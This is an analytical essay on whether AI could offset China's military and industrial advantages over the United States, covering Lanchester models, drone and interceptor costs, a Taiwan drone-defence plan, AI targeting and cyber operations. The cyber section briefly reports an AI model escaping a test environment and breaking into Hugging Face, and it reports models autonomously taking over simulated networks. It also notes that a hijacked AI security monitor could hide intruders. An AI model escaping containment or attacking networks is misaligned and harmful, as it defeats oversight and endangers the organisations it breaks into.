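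New weapons count only if they reach the battle, and American ones would have to cross the Pacific. *Optimization in a non-linear Lanchester-type model involving supply units* (2020) extends the equations to include supply units. In the simpler version above, sinking a cargo ship full of missiles has the same effect as slowing the factory that made them.

### The price of shooting something down

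A country can also make up for smaller numbers by destroying enemy weapons cheaply. The usual measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends to defeat a weapon divided by what the other side spent on it. Scharre's figures are about $4 million for a Patriot interceptor and about $35,000 for a Shahed, an Iranian attack drone, so shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot gives a ratio of about 114 to 1. Some recent estimates put the Shahed at $7,000. The table uses both Shahed prices and assumes that every interceptor hits.

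| Interceptor | Price | Ratio against a $35,000 drone | Ratio against a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 | 571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

A ratio below 1 means the defender spends less than the attacker. Only Merops, a system that launches small interceptor drones, has a ratio below 1, and only if a Shahed costs $35,000. If the defender fires two interceptors at each target, every ratio doubles.

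The Patriot has a large qualitative edge over Merops because it can stop ballistic missiles, which Merops cannot. But the Patriot is at a huge cost disadvantage against drones, while Merops can give its owner a cost edge. An offset could rest on either kind of edge, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, software that helped a Patriot hit more often would do little about a cost ratio of 114 to 1.

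A bad cost ratio is sometimes worth accepting. The E-3 Sentry, an American radar aircraft, costs about $300 million, so a Patriot interceptor that saves one is worth many times its price. A rich country can also outspend a poor one for a while, but the United States could not count on outspending China, and money does not help if the factory has no more interceptors to sell.

Ballistic missiles are a harder problem because nobody can stop one for $15,000. The SM-3, which ships fire at ballistic missiles, costs around $43 million, according to a talk by the airpower analyst Justin Bronk summarised in *Air and Missile Defense, Precision Strike, and the Indo-Pacific* (Laird, 2026). Standard practice is to fire two at each incoming missile, which costs about as much as an F-35. Bronk thinks most air forces would do better to spend more on hardening and dispersing their bases. Ukrainian airbases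 have survived more than a hundred attacks each, partly because crews tow their aircraft into the trees when warned.

### If AI makes cheap weapons better

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, applied the square law to robotic aircraft in January 2026. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) considered quantity against quality, along with hiding, command and cyber operations. They concluded that the American military should look for ways to use AI to support "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

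ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes an example in which 300 fighters, each nine times as lethal as its opponents, face 950 cheaper drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left, after losing roughly two aircraft for every fighter they destroyed.

The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang, a propeller plane. RAND treats it as close to the largest advantage one side can hope for against a capable opponent. If that is right, quality can make up for little more than a three-to-one disadvantage in numbers.

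Large numbers of aircraft used to be expensive too, because each extra one needed a trained pilot. An AI-controlled aircraft needs no pilot, ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years and test it occasionally, like a missile. RAND estimates that China's J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would. At equal budgets, a J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective as the drone to be worth its price, well above RAND's ceiling of nine. At that price ratio, 950 drones would cost about as much as 200 of the better aircraft.

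RAND's calculation assumes that every drone can reach the battle, find a target and fire. A stealth fighter that kills from beyond the range of a drone's radar could have an edge far greater than nine, because the drone would never get to shoot. The Me 262's failure is also weak evidence of the limits of quality, because numbers were not the only cause. American pilots caught many of the jets during takeoff or landing, and Germany was short of fuel and trained pilots.

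Even if RAND is right, China could build the robots too. If both sides have similar AI-controlled aircraft, their effectiveness cancels out in the equations and the side with more aircraft wins. If China had three times as many drones of the same type, American software would have to make each American drone nine times as effective as a Chinese one to compensate. Replacing pilots with software could even remove an American advantage, because American aircrews have far more combat experience than China's. AI could therefore make manufacturing matter more instead of offsetting China's lead in it.

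Ukraine repeatedly invented new ways to use drones, but Russia copied them and increased production beyond what Ukraine could match. A 2024 CNAS report, quoted by FlightGlobal, calls Ukraine "a cautionary tale" for the United States. Stacie Pettyjohn, who co-wrote the report and directs the defence programme at CNAS, said of a possible war with China, "I don't know if it's going to be a fair fight" (Saballa, 2024, *US Needs Longer-Range Drones for Potential China-Taiwan Conflict*).

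Scharre writes that America "simply isn't good at building anything cheaply". The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in 2023, was supposed to field thousands of low-cost autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds.

### Hellscape

China's lead in drones matters less if the two sides need them for different jobs. Drones can attack a slow landing craft much more easily than they can protect one, so Taiwan might not need as many as China has.

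Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026), in *Hellscape for Taiwan*, turn this into a plan. Admiral Paparo had proposed the "hellscape" as an American operation, but unless American troops were already on Taiwan, they would need drones with much longer range, which would cost more and be fewer in number. Pettyjohn and Campbell would rather Taiwan did it, with tens of thousands of drones in four zones that grow deadlier towards the beach.

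The first zone starts 80 kilometres from shore. Long-range drones, missiles, explosive boats and underwater vehicles would attack any ship they met, because Chinese jamming would make it too hard to pick out the most valuable ones. Between 40 and 5 kilometres from shore, the defenders would lay sea mines, then send salvoes of 15 to 20 drones at the landing craft as they slowed to get through them. Over the last 5 kilometres, which take about ten minutes to cross, soldiers on shore could see the craft and aim small drones and rockets at them directly. On the beach, more mines would hold the survivors in place while drones attacked them.

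Pettyjohn and Campbell calculate that in the outer zone, a raid by 100 Shahed-type drones and 50 Harpoon anti-ship missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three. At $35,000 each, they would cost $3.5 million, which is little for two damaged warships, but most of the hits depend on the more expensive missiles. China has more than 140 major surface warships. If every raid did equally well, damaging 100 ships would take about 1,000 drones and 500 Harpoons. Later raids might do better if the fleet ran out of interceptors, or worse if Chinese bombing had destroyed the launchers.

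These figures are calculations, and nobody has tried such a raid on a modern fleet. Ukraine's record is encouraging, though. It sank 13 Russian ships in the Black Sea over two years with explosive boats and anti-ship missiles, and Scharre puts the price of a boat that can cripple a warship at $300,000. The larger obstacle is that Taiwan doesn't have the drones and makes no more than about 10,000 small ones a year.

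### Distance and air defences

Small drones could help Taiwan on its beaches but not American forces coming from Guam, as Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute in London points out in *America's Drone Delusion* (2025). Even the Geran-2, Russia's version of the Shahed, has a range of only 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres, too short to reach Taiwan from Guam.

Longer range makes drones more expensive. According to Bronk's *Foreign Affairs* article, a one-way attack drone suited to the Pacific would probably cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The stealthy robotic aircraft that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters would cost $20 million to $30 million each, too much to lose in large numbers. China can launch from its own coast, so its drones need less range. If an American drone costs $350,000 because it has to cross an ocean, and a Chinese one costs $35,000, China gets ten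 for the price of one. Attack drones mostly hit ships and bases rather than each other, so the square law would overstate the American disadvantage, but even under the linear law each American drone would have to be ten times as effective as a Chinese one.

Pettyjohn adds, in *America's Eroding Airpower* (2025), that cheap drones cannot get through air defences as strong as China's. In the talk that Laird summarises, Bronk said that a Ukrainian strike on an important target can take 250 to 400 drones at $30,000 to $50,000 each. That comes to $7.5 million to $20 million, enough to buy two to six LRASMs. The warheads that get through are small, so they can set fire to an oil refinery but do little to a factory or a hardened base. Bronk sees cheap drones mainly as decoys that help a few expensive missiles reach the target.

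Defenders of expensive aircraft prefer to compare cost per effect, the price of getting a job done, rather than the price of each machine. The Military Times opinion article *Fighters and bombers are what America needs to win, not quadcopters* (2024) claims that one stealth aircraft did the work of 19 cheaper ones in the 1991 war against Iraq. The square law does not apply to a task like bombing a bridge, because it is not a duel, so an aircraft that does the work of 19 others is worth buying at up to 19 times the price of one of them. But the figure comes from a war against a much weaker opponent, and China has had 35 years to prepare for stealth.

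The Mitchell Institute's *Strategic Attack Denying Sanctuary* (2026) asks the Air Force to do this kind of analysis before choosing a mix of weapons, and cites studies that recommend at least 200 B-21 stealth bombers. The Stimson Center's *America's New Stealth Jets Don't Need Pilots* (2025) argues that missiles and drones can already do most of the new crewed aircraft's jobs at far lower cost. But a missile is used once, while a bomber that survives can fly again the next day. The right mix therefore depends largely on how many bombers China would shoot down, which nobody outside the two militaries is in a good position to know.

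The two camps disagree less about missiles and drones than their papers' titles suggest. Keating, in *Mass Drones to Save Missiles*, wants large numbers of affordable long-range drones so that the United States can save its precision missiles for targets that need them. Bronk would also send cheap drones in with the missiles, and the raid that Pettyjohn and Campbell describe uses both. The camps disagree mostly about which weapons to spend additional money on. For American forces in the Pacific, Bronk has the better case, because drones are no longer cheap when they have to fly long distances.

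Bronk's own remedy also faces the problem of numbers. Despite China's lead in drones, its military has put most of its effort into crewed aircraft, large warships and advanced missiles. Bronk expects it to have about 1,000 J-20s by 2030, while the US Air Force bought only 48 F-35s in 2025. He calls the remaining American edge in high-end air and naval forces slim. Under the square law, aircraft that are 50 percent more effective can offset only about 22 percent more enemy aircraft.

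### Where the equations break down

Lanchester's laws fit some real battles better than others. The best-known success, one of several tests listed in *Lanchester combat models*, is J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, which closely reproduced the American losses. But when the Dupuy Institute looked at two collections of historical battles, the ratio of forces did not predict the winner well in either. Armies usually retreat or surrender long before they lose everyone, and a frightened force may do so after losing very little. The equations also leave out weather, bad decisions and luck. Ships fire missiles in bursts rather than a steady stream, so naval analysts often use a separate salvo model.

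Terrain can help the smaller side by preventing the larger one from fighting all at once. If 300 attackers have to come in three waves of 100, and the defenders destroy each wave before the next arrives, the attackers' strength falls from 300² to 3 × 100², and the edge that 100 defenders need falls from nine to three. Taiwan has few beaches that suit a large landing, and Pettyjohn and Campbell expect landing craft to approach in waves of about 20. But American ships and aircraft arriving from Guam, Hawaii and California would also reach the battle a few at a time and would lose strength in the same way.

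Some losses also matter far more than others. By one estimate that Pettyjohn and Campbell cite, the Chinese navy's own amphibious ships can land about 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with more than 156,000 Allied troops on the first day in Normandy. Losing a few of those ships early would hurt the invasion more than losing many patrol boats. The United States has a similar weakness in radar aircraft, with about 15 worn-out E-3s to China's roughly 60 modern equivalents. Losing a few E-3s could leave American fighters with a much poorer view of the battle.

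The equations are least accurate when one side cannot find the other. A submarine that China fails to detect can sink ships without taking fire, so k<sub>China</sub> is close to zero and the number of Chinese warships nearby hardly affects the result. The submarine is limited by its supply of torpedoes and missiles. Such an advantage can be much greater than nine to one, but it can vanish quickly if the enemy learns to find the hidden forces.

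## What AI adds on the battlefield

Software can help find hidden forces by searching through more sensor data than people could read. China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity, and it eventually aims to track American submarines around the globe, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026). If China succeeded, the United States would lose its clearest qualitative edge.

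Both countries also want AI to plan strikes, keep drones working when an enemy jams them, and break into computer networks. These uses affect different parts of the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result.

### Finding targets in sensor data

Satellites, aircraft and drones collect far more images than analysts can look at. Computer-vision software learns from labelled pictures what a ship or a missile launcher looks like, then marks likely ones in new images so that analysts can check those first. This speeds up the first steps of the kill chain, finding and identifying a target. The Pentagon has been developing one such system, Maven, since 2017.

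The software needs sensors that can see the target, a link to carry the data, and many labelled examples of enemy equipment. American forces have trouble getting the labelled examples. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, quotes the manager of an Army AI project who said in 2024 that the Army's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled. The Navy keeps only a tiny fraction of the data its warships produce.

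An opponent can counter the software by deceiving it. US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes how Chinese troops train for this more systematically. They learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to slip false data into an opponent's systems, and to swamp its computers with noise.

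AI can also help with deception. RAND's study of future warfare describes "fog of war machines". According to ScienceBlog, this software would direct swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, move troops while no satellite was overhead, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. The phrase comes from a 2019 essay in the online magazine War on the Rocks, which called such programs "automated deception planners".

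Burdette and colleagues give two reasons why a hiding force could still evade an enemy with much better computers. First, combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Second, no computer can analyse information it doesn't have. The second reason is stronger. Delivery companies face NP-hard problems every day and manage with nearly optimal answers. But if a decoy gives off the same radar echo and heat as a ship, better software will not tell them apart, although a different kind of sensor might.

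Decoys can waste a lot of missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 transport ships cross the Taiwan Strait among 900 decoys, such as small boats with reflectors that make them look large on radar. The software flags 90 percent of the transports and, by mistake, 10 percent of the decoys, which comes to 90 of each. If the United States fires 400 missiles evenly at everything flagged, 200 go to decoys. If better disguises raise the error rate on decoys to 50 percent, the software flags 450 decoys, and only about 67 of the 400 missiles go to transports.

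Taiwan and the United States probably have more to gain from hiding than an invader does. A truck-mounted missile launcher can wait in a tunnel, while large ships must cross open water and slow down near one of a few beaches. At short range, a soldier or a drone camera can tell a car ferry from a small decoy boat with a radar reflector. American air bases are the main exception. They don't move and China knows where they are, so deception can at most make it harder to tell which aircraft and shelters are worth hitting.

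### Planning strikes and deciding to fire

After finding a target, officers have to confirm what it is, choose a weapon, check for civilians and friendly troops, and approve the attack. AI can gather information for these steps and suggest a weapon. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the American military, said that computer vision raised the number of targets its processes could handle from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000. These figures, which Steckler reports, do not show how many of the targets were correct or worth attacking.

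In a war with China, 5,000 targets a day would be far more than American forces could attack from a distance. Their JASSMs and LRASMs combined would run out before they had fired one at each target on the first day's list. Faster planning would be more valuable if it helped commanders choose the 50 most important ships to attack, or warned them that two squadrons were about to fire at the same ship.

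AI also speeds up only some of the work. Suppose that analysts take 60 minutes to identify a ship, a commander takes 30 minutes to approve the attack, and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Software that does the analysts' part ten times as fast would cut the total from 120 minutes to 66. The 54 minutes saved are still useful, because a ship sailing at 15 knots would cover 25 kilometres in that time and could cross the whole strait in under five hours.

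Permission to fire can take much longer than 30 minutes. American pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for it in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not define "appropriate". Some Chinese writers see the delay as a weakness to exploit. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) cites articles by Wang Ronghui in the Chinese military's newspaper about a strategy of "dissipative warfare", which would create disorder faster than an enemy's procedures could deal with it. Ruzic reads this as a plan to act while Western officers are still reviewing their options.

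An enemy can also bomb the headquarters, cut its communications or give it false information. Krohley (2025) writes in *Anchoring Intelligence* that American military AI is "only as good as" its inputs. Commanders who learn to trust a system that is usually right may be slow to notice when someone has given it false information.

Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep mission command, in which senior officers set the goals and local units decide how to reach them. They do not expect a single AI system to direct every ship and aircraft, or swarms to make all their own decisions. A unit at the front sees things that headquarters does not, while headquarters knows about the wider battle, and AI does not remove that difference. Mission command is especially likely to persist around Taiwan, where jamming would often cut units off from headquarters, although a force that had to save scarce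 missiles for the best targets would still want someone at the centre to allocate them.

### Drones that keep working under jamming

Most drones in Ukraine need a pilot to steer them using video from their cameras. A jammer can break the radio link or block the GPS signal, which usually makes the drone miss or crash. Ukrainian companies have added software for terminal guidance, which means steering during the last part of the flight. The pilot selects a target, and if the link fails, the drone keeps the target in view and steers itself the rest of the way. This software affects the strike itself, near the end of the kill chain.

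A March 2025 CSIS report, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, about a fivefold increase at the midpoints. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module for $300. If a drone costs $500 without the module and 15 percent arrive, each arrival costs about $3,300. If the module raises the price to $800 and 75 percent arrive, each arrival costs about $1,100.

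This is the best available measurement of what AI adds to a weapon, and it shows a large effect. But the report found that the strikes were still imprecise, so a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it. A human pilot also still chooses the target. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which it would not have done if the software could replace them. The chief executive of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that the state of swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, was "overstated".

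A drone needs a camera and a small onboard computer to guide itself, and both add weight and use battery power. The best object-recognition models that fit on such computers perform roughly 30 percent worse than the versions that run in a laboratory. Smoke, rain, decoys and unfamiliar ground reduce performance further, and soldiers can also shoot the drone down.

Pilots can also defeat jamming without AI, by flying drones that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable to carry the video and the pilot's commands. Both armies in Ukraine use these drones at the front, but the method would not work for a drone flying from Guam to Taiwan, so American forces in the Pacific have more need of autonomy. Autonomy would also be harder to achieve there, because software that navigates by comparing the ground with satellite images has little to compare over open sea, and drones with other sensors cost more. Autonomy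 is easier for larger aircraft, and Steckler thinks the robotic wingmen the US Air Force is testing can probably carry enough computing power and sensors for capable autonomy soon.

Both sides in Ukraine have adapted quickly to each other. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve a new unmanned system, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new system fails, "we simply stop using it". Ruzic writes that the makers of Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that costs $30,000 to $35,000, respond within weeks to problems operators report. Russia claimed a 77.7 percent hit rate for the Lancet by mid-2024. It has a motive to exaggerate, but outside trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by then.

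Sanctions have not kept Russia from getting the chips it needs for AI-guided drones. Its Lancet drone contains smuggled Jetson modules, small computers made by the American company Nvidia that Ukrainian drones also use. Russian engineers have also taken apart captured Bumblebee drones, which Eric Schmidt funded and which steer themselves in the final attack. China is far better placed than Russia to build both the computers and the drones.

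### Cyber operations

A cyberattack can affect any step of the kill chain by disabling the computers it depends on. Hackers might corrupt an enemy's target data, shut down a port's loading system or cut the link between a radar and a missile battery. They need a flaw in the software, a way to reach it, and enough knowledge of the system to cause a useful failure at the right time. Defenders can repair the flaw, disconnect the system, watch for intruders or switch to radios and paper.

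Cyber operations have mostly had less effect on wars and crises than strategists expected. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of expert hackers has been the main limit, and that AI is removing it. If so, a country could attack hundreds of systems at once instead of a few.

Recent tests support the claim about expertise. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's previous model had never succeeded. The security company Irregular, which also tests models on real software and hardware, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63 percent of the easy tasks, 30 percent of the medium ones,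 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the most difficult category.

A test on a simulated network can show that a model can break in, move between machines and recover from mistakes, but it shows much less about how an attack would go during a war. AISI notes that its networks have lacked active defenders and the security tools of a well-protected organisation, and that a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. The December test also ran with the model's safeguards off, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. A Chinese air-defence network would have active defenders and would use equipment that no outsider had seen, and parts of it might not be connected to the internet. The attacker would also have to keep the network disabled for the hours that mattered.

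Defenders also have AI. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes a case in which an AI model escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's own AI agents helped it detect the break-in almost at once. The article predicts that AI will help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. Burdette and colleagues also see an eventual benefit for defenders, because an attacker today needs only one flaw in millions of lines of code, and AI could help programmers write software with far fewer flaws. They add that AI systems give hackers a new target. An intruder who took control of an AI security monitor could hide from everyone relying on it.

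The American lead in AI models could be worth more in hacking than in small drones, because hackers can use the largest models in data centres. But the United States has a great deal to defend, including the ports, railways and commercial networks that would supply its forces across the Pacific, so the country with the better hacking model would not necessarily suffer less damage. The ability to attack is also spreading. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, RAND, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 enabled people without special expertise to carry out cyberattacks, which the models of 2025 had mostly failed to do.

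### Having the best model and using it

A lead in AI research helps a military only after its units have the software and know how to use it. *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, a study of the US Air Force from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the real test is "not invention, but integration". RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise compares the contest with China to a marathon of adoption rather than a sprint to invent one decisive system.

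The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets a very ambitious goal for adoption. It calls for an "AI-first" military "across all components, from front to back", and says that this means reinventing how the forces operate as well as adding AI to what they already do. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, used autonomous drones as a test of whether the military could manage this. The study found eight bottlenecks:

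1. Technology: the software that fits on a small drone still struggles with bad weather, deception and unfamiliar places.
2. Culture: the Army spent about a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones that could not fly in the same weather. Some units left the drones behind when they deployed, while the Army kept publishing papers in praise of the idea.
3. Bureaucracy: officials in the Replicator drone programme had to use the armed services' existing contracts. For one type of attack drone, one office managed the aircraft and another managed its warhead.
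4. Politics: Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old surveillance drone to pay for a better one, and lawmakers protect weapons programmes that employ their voters.
5. Industry: American drone makers rely on Chinese parts. A company that builds unmanned ships also has to compete for engines with AI data centres, which buy the same ones for their generators.
6. Testing: the Navy's Fire Scout robotic helicopter first flew about a year after the contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until six years later.
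7. Integration: units need training, spare batteries, rules for sharing airspace and a plan for using the new weapon. In 2024, the captain of an American warship fighting Yemen's Houthi movement put off installing an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat.
8. Oversight: a person still has to approve the use of force, and the military has not written rules of engagement for autonomous weapons.

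Steckler expects a major war to loosen most of these limits. Congress would pay, officers would take more risks and the Pentagon would shorten its reviews. But new factories and retrained units might not be ready in time. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send Ukraine F-16s, a fighter that other countries had flown for decades, and the first jets arrived in August 2024.

The LUCAS attack drone is evidence that the Pentagon can sometimes move faster. Its maker, SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later. The company saved time by copying Iran's Shahed drone. The United States can evidently field a simple weapon quickly when someone else has already proved the design, but the example is less useful for judging how fast it could adopt a new way of fighting.

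Removing every bottleneck would also be a mistake. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74 percent and its budget by 80 percent. That may get software to units sooner, but a captain who already doubts AI systems has less reason to trust one that few people have tested. Steckler proposes speeding up testing while keeping people accountable for the use of force. Ukraine's practice of testing at the front makes sense for small drones that cost a few hundred dollars, but it would be dangerous for software that recommends which ships to sink.

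The government can also lose the use of a leading model through a dispute with its developer, as it did with Anthropic. The military had built Anthropic's Claude into Maven and reportedly used it in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The company and the Pentagon then disagreed over the use of AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. By early March 2026 the government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which effectively barred it from government work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the limits Anthropic had demanded, and some of their employees resigned in protest.

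Google left Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, then dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025. The Pentagon can switch suppliers, but it then has to test the new model and retrain its users. Bresnick and colleagues are concerned by the failed negotiations with Anthropic because they want AI companies to send engineers to work alongside the military, which requires a lasting relationship.

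### What the Chinese military is building

China calls its own effort "intelligentization", the third phase of its military modernisation, after buying modern equipment and connecting it through networks. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It reports that the PLA wanted AI for every kind of operation, and that its projects include tracking ships, choosing targets on land, at sea and in space, steering unmanned vehicles and defending networks. Many projects allow only a short time for development, so the PLA can try a large number of cheap ideas and drop the failures.

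These documents are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weaker evidence of what works. Many of the projects closely resemble American ones. The PLA has asked for large numbers of cheap drones, as the Pentagon did under its Replicator program, and for networks that link the sensors and weapons of different services, which the Pentagon has long wanted too.

China may already lead in drone swarms. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised about 200 autonomous drones. A Taiwan-based analyst said that China might have overtaken the United States in AI for swarms, according to Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). Ruzic also describes an exercise off Zhuhai in southern China in which unmanned boats coordinated patrols and interceptions. The televised test doesn't show how the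 swarm would perform in combat, because nobody was trying to jam or shoot down the drones and state television would not have shown a failed test.

Even so, working drone swarms would suit China particularly well. Ukrainian soldiers say that a new pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective, so a country that builds millions of drones can run short of people to fly them. If one soldier could direct 200 drones, China could send many more of the drones it builds into combat.

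The PLA has serious obstacles of its own. Partly because it has little combat experience, it lacks much of the data that military AI needs, such as recordings of the signals that foreign radars and weapons give off. Chinese leaders also distrust their chain of command. They hope AI can help inexperienced officers understand a fast-moving battle, but Bresnick and colleagues point out that such officers may rely on it too much and misread what an opponent is doing. An experienced commander is more likely to notice when the AI's advice is wrong.

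Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Defense News that Chinese researchers openly acknowledge in their published work that China cannot currently close its overall gap with the United States in military AI. Bresnick and colleagues credit the United States with advantages in technical talent, operational experience and compute (the chips and power available to train and run AI models).

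### Who gains more

For small drones, the evidence supports Scharre's view that AI will not give the United States a major lead. The drones' guidance software runs on modest chips that even a country under sanctions can get, so China, which has more drones, would usually gain more from it.

The United States has a better chance of gaining an advantage over China in planning and cyber operations. Staff can run the largest models in data centers far from the fighting, and American officers have more experience to draw on when judging the results. The size of that advantage is uncertain because no country has used such systems against an opponent with comparable ones, and the American lead depends on units adopting the software before the war starts.

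AI could also change how much factories matter without favouring either side. In the earlier equation for a war with replacements, T is shorter when the fighting uses up forces faster. If AI made every weapon on both sides five times as effective, T would fall to a fifth. In the invented example, where China starts behind but builds faster, T would fall from 24 months to 4.8. The edge the United States needed to break even would fall from 2.9 to just under 1, because the two forces would destroy each other before China's extra production had much effect.

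That result depends on the United States starting with more usable weapons within reach of Taiwan, which is doubtful for missiles and false for small drones. A side that is behind in both stocks and production gains nothing from a faster war. Widespread deception would have the opposite effect on T, because if both sides waste most of their missiles on decoys, their forces last longer and they need far more missiles. China's factories would then have more time to affect the outcome.

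## Whether AI can stand in for engineers and factory workers

If AI could do the work of the engineers and factory workers that the United States lacks, the country could expand its industrial base in time to close the gap with China, and would have less need for an offset. AI agents already do a great deal of software engineering, but there is much less evidence that AI can engineer physical products, and even less that it can do factory work.

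### From software to missiles

AI agents are most useful to engineers when the agents can check their own work quickly. In software, an agent can write a program, run it, see where it fails and correct the mistakes within minutes. Rewriting an existing program in another language suits agents especially well, because they can compare the new version with the old one.

A missile designer has to build and fly something to get an equally reliable answer. Still, guidance, radar and communications all depend on software, so some of the gain carries over to weapons. For that software, China's six- or seven-to-one lead in new engineers matters less than it used to, although Chinese engineers have AI agents too.

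An opinion article in The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, cites a cruise missile that went from concept to flight test in 16 weeks. The article attributes this speed to AI-driven manufacturing and concludes that a country able to sharply increase weapons production in weeks rather than years has a decisive advantage.

The figure comes from a joint announcement by the missile's makers, Divergent, which 3D-prints parts for cars and aircraft, and CoAspire, the small firm in charge of the missile (Divergent, 2025). Divergent took CoAspire's design and worked out how to make the fuselage, wings and fins. It planned to deliver the first of these parts within ten weeks, and a complete missile flew after 16 weeks.

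CoAspire had already received the Air Force contract in April 2023, two years before the announcement, according to a profile by Navy SBIR (2024), the Navy's research programme for small businesses. The missile also reuses internal parts from a training weapon that CoAspire began developing in 2020. So the 16 weeks cover the structure, assembly and first flight, but not the earlier design work or any mass production. Divergent doesn't separate the time saved by AI from the time saved by 3D printing.

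Divergent has since done the same with a small jet aircraft called Venom. Defense Daily's *Venom Prototype Flew 71 Days After Design Start* reports that Mach Industries, a weapons start-up, drew up the requirements and basic layout, and Divergent designed and printed the structure. Two fast prototypes are decent evidence that a company can now make a new airframe in a few months, but they don't show how soon it could make a thousand.

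The Extended Range Attack Munition (ERAM), a cheap cruise missile that the US Air Force is developing for Ukraine and for its own use, is a better guide to production. Its developers took less than 16 months to get from the first contract to a test with a live warhead in January 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *US Air Force tests 400-kilometer range cruise missile for Ukraine program*, production began in spring 2025 and the first 840 missiles were due in October 2026. The first batch would therefore take about a year and a half to make, even if it stayed on schedule.

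That is still quick by the Pentagon's standards, since a Tomahawk takes about three years. But the missile in the January test seems to have come from a rival company, Zone 5 (Molinelli 2026, *Live test at Eglin for the ERAM*), so this isn't a success for the 16-week missile. CoAspire also had a contract to develop an ERAM prototype, but the Latvian news site Inbox.lv reports that only Zone 5 had received production orders.

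### Why faster design may not mean faster output

Suppose a new missile takes seven years: two to design it, two to test it, and three to build a plant and produce it in quantity. If AI makes design ten times as fast, that stage takes 0.2 years and the total falls to 5.2, about a quarter less. Even if design took no time, the other stages would take five years.

| What gets faster | Design | Testing | Plant and production | Total |
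|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 2 years | 3 years | 7 years |
| Design, tenfold | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 5.2 |
| Design and testing, tenfold | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.4 |
| The same, and the plant twofold | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

To save more than half the time, AI would have to speed up the physical work as well. In testing, simulations can replace some flights, and software can analyse the results overnight. But engineers still need to fire real rocket motors, shake electronics and see whether the warhead goes off, and they may have to wait weeks for a turn on a test range. In the last stage, people have to pour concrete, install machine tools, train workers and find suppliers for every part. AI can help plan this work, but it can't speed up the delivery of equipment, such as a furnace that a supplier needs.

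The Pentagon could also save time by building the plant while the missile is still in testing. In the example, that would cut the total with AI-speed design from 5.2 years to 3.2, a bigger gain than AI provided. But a late test could reveal a flaw after the factory has started work. The Pentagon overlapped testing and production of the F-35, then had to pay to fix aircraft it had already bought.

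A new design would also not directly increase the supply of the missiles that American forces run out of in wargames. Engineers finished designing the JASSM and the LRASM years ago, and the shortages are in rocket motors, seekers and factory space.

AI could still help if engineers used it to design missiles that are easier to make. CoAspire uses commercial off-the-shelf parts where it can, and its missile cruises on a small turbojet instead of a scarce rocket motor. Divergent says its printers and robots can switch between products without expensive new tooling. If that works at scale, a factory that makes car parts in peacetime could make missile bodies in wartime, and the three-year stage would shrink too. But Divergent gave no production rate when it announced the missile, and a printed fuselage still needs an engine, a guidance system and a warhead made elsewhere.

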